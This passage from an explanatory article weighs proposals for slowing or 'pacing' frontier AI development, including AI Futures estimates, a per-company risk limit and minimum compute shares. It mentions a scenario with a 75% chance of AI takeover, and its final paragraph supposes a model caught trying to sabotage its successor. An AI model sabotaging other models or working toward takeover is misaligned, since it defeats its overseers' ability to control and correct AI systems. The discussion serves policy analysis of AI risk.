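The opposite fear is that a slowdown will never end. One OpenAI employee who signed the letter promised to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates." A purely American slowdown is unlikely to become permanent, because competition limits how long it can last. AI Futures puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because it learns so much from their models. An agreement that included China would give safety researchers the most time,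 but it could last for decades and is the most likely to become permanent.

Choosing when to start is also difficult. AI Futures would begin pacing in earnest when companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. The team's median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be worthwhile today. They agree on running a moderate trial now so that officials and auditors can learn how to carry out pacing.

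For ending or loosening a slowdown, the risk limit looks like the most rational guide, since companies could move faster once they had shown it was safe. AI Futures illustrates it with a limit of about 1% per company per month. With three companies, the chance of disaster after 17 months would be:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

AI Futures acknowledges that such a limit is enormously high, but compares it with a 75% chance of an AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, in a scenario it invented as an example. Skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and someone who believed them would expect the limit never to restrain anyone. The result would therefore depend largely on who assessed the risk.

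A government could also use those judgments to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares of compute are harder to abuse, because they apply to every frontier company equally and an auditor can check the arithmetic. But they are blunter. A company that caught its model trying to sabotage the next one could keep running the saboteur and still comply, as long as 70% of its computers were serving customers.
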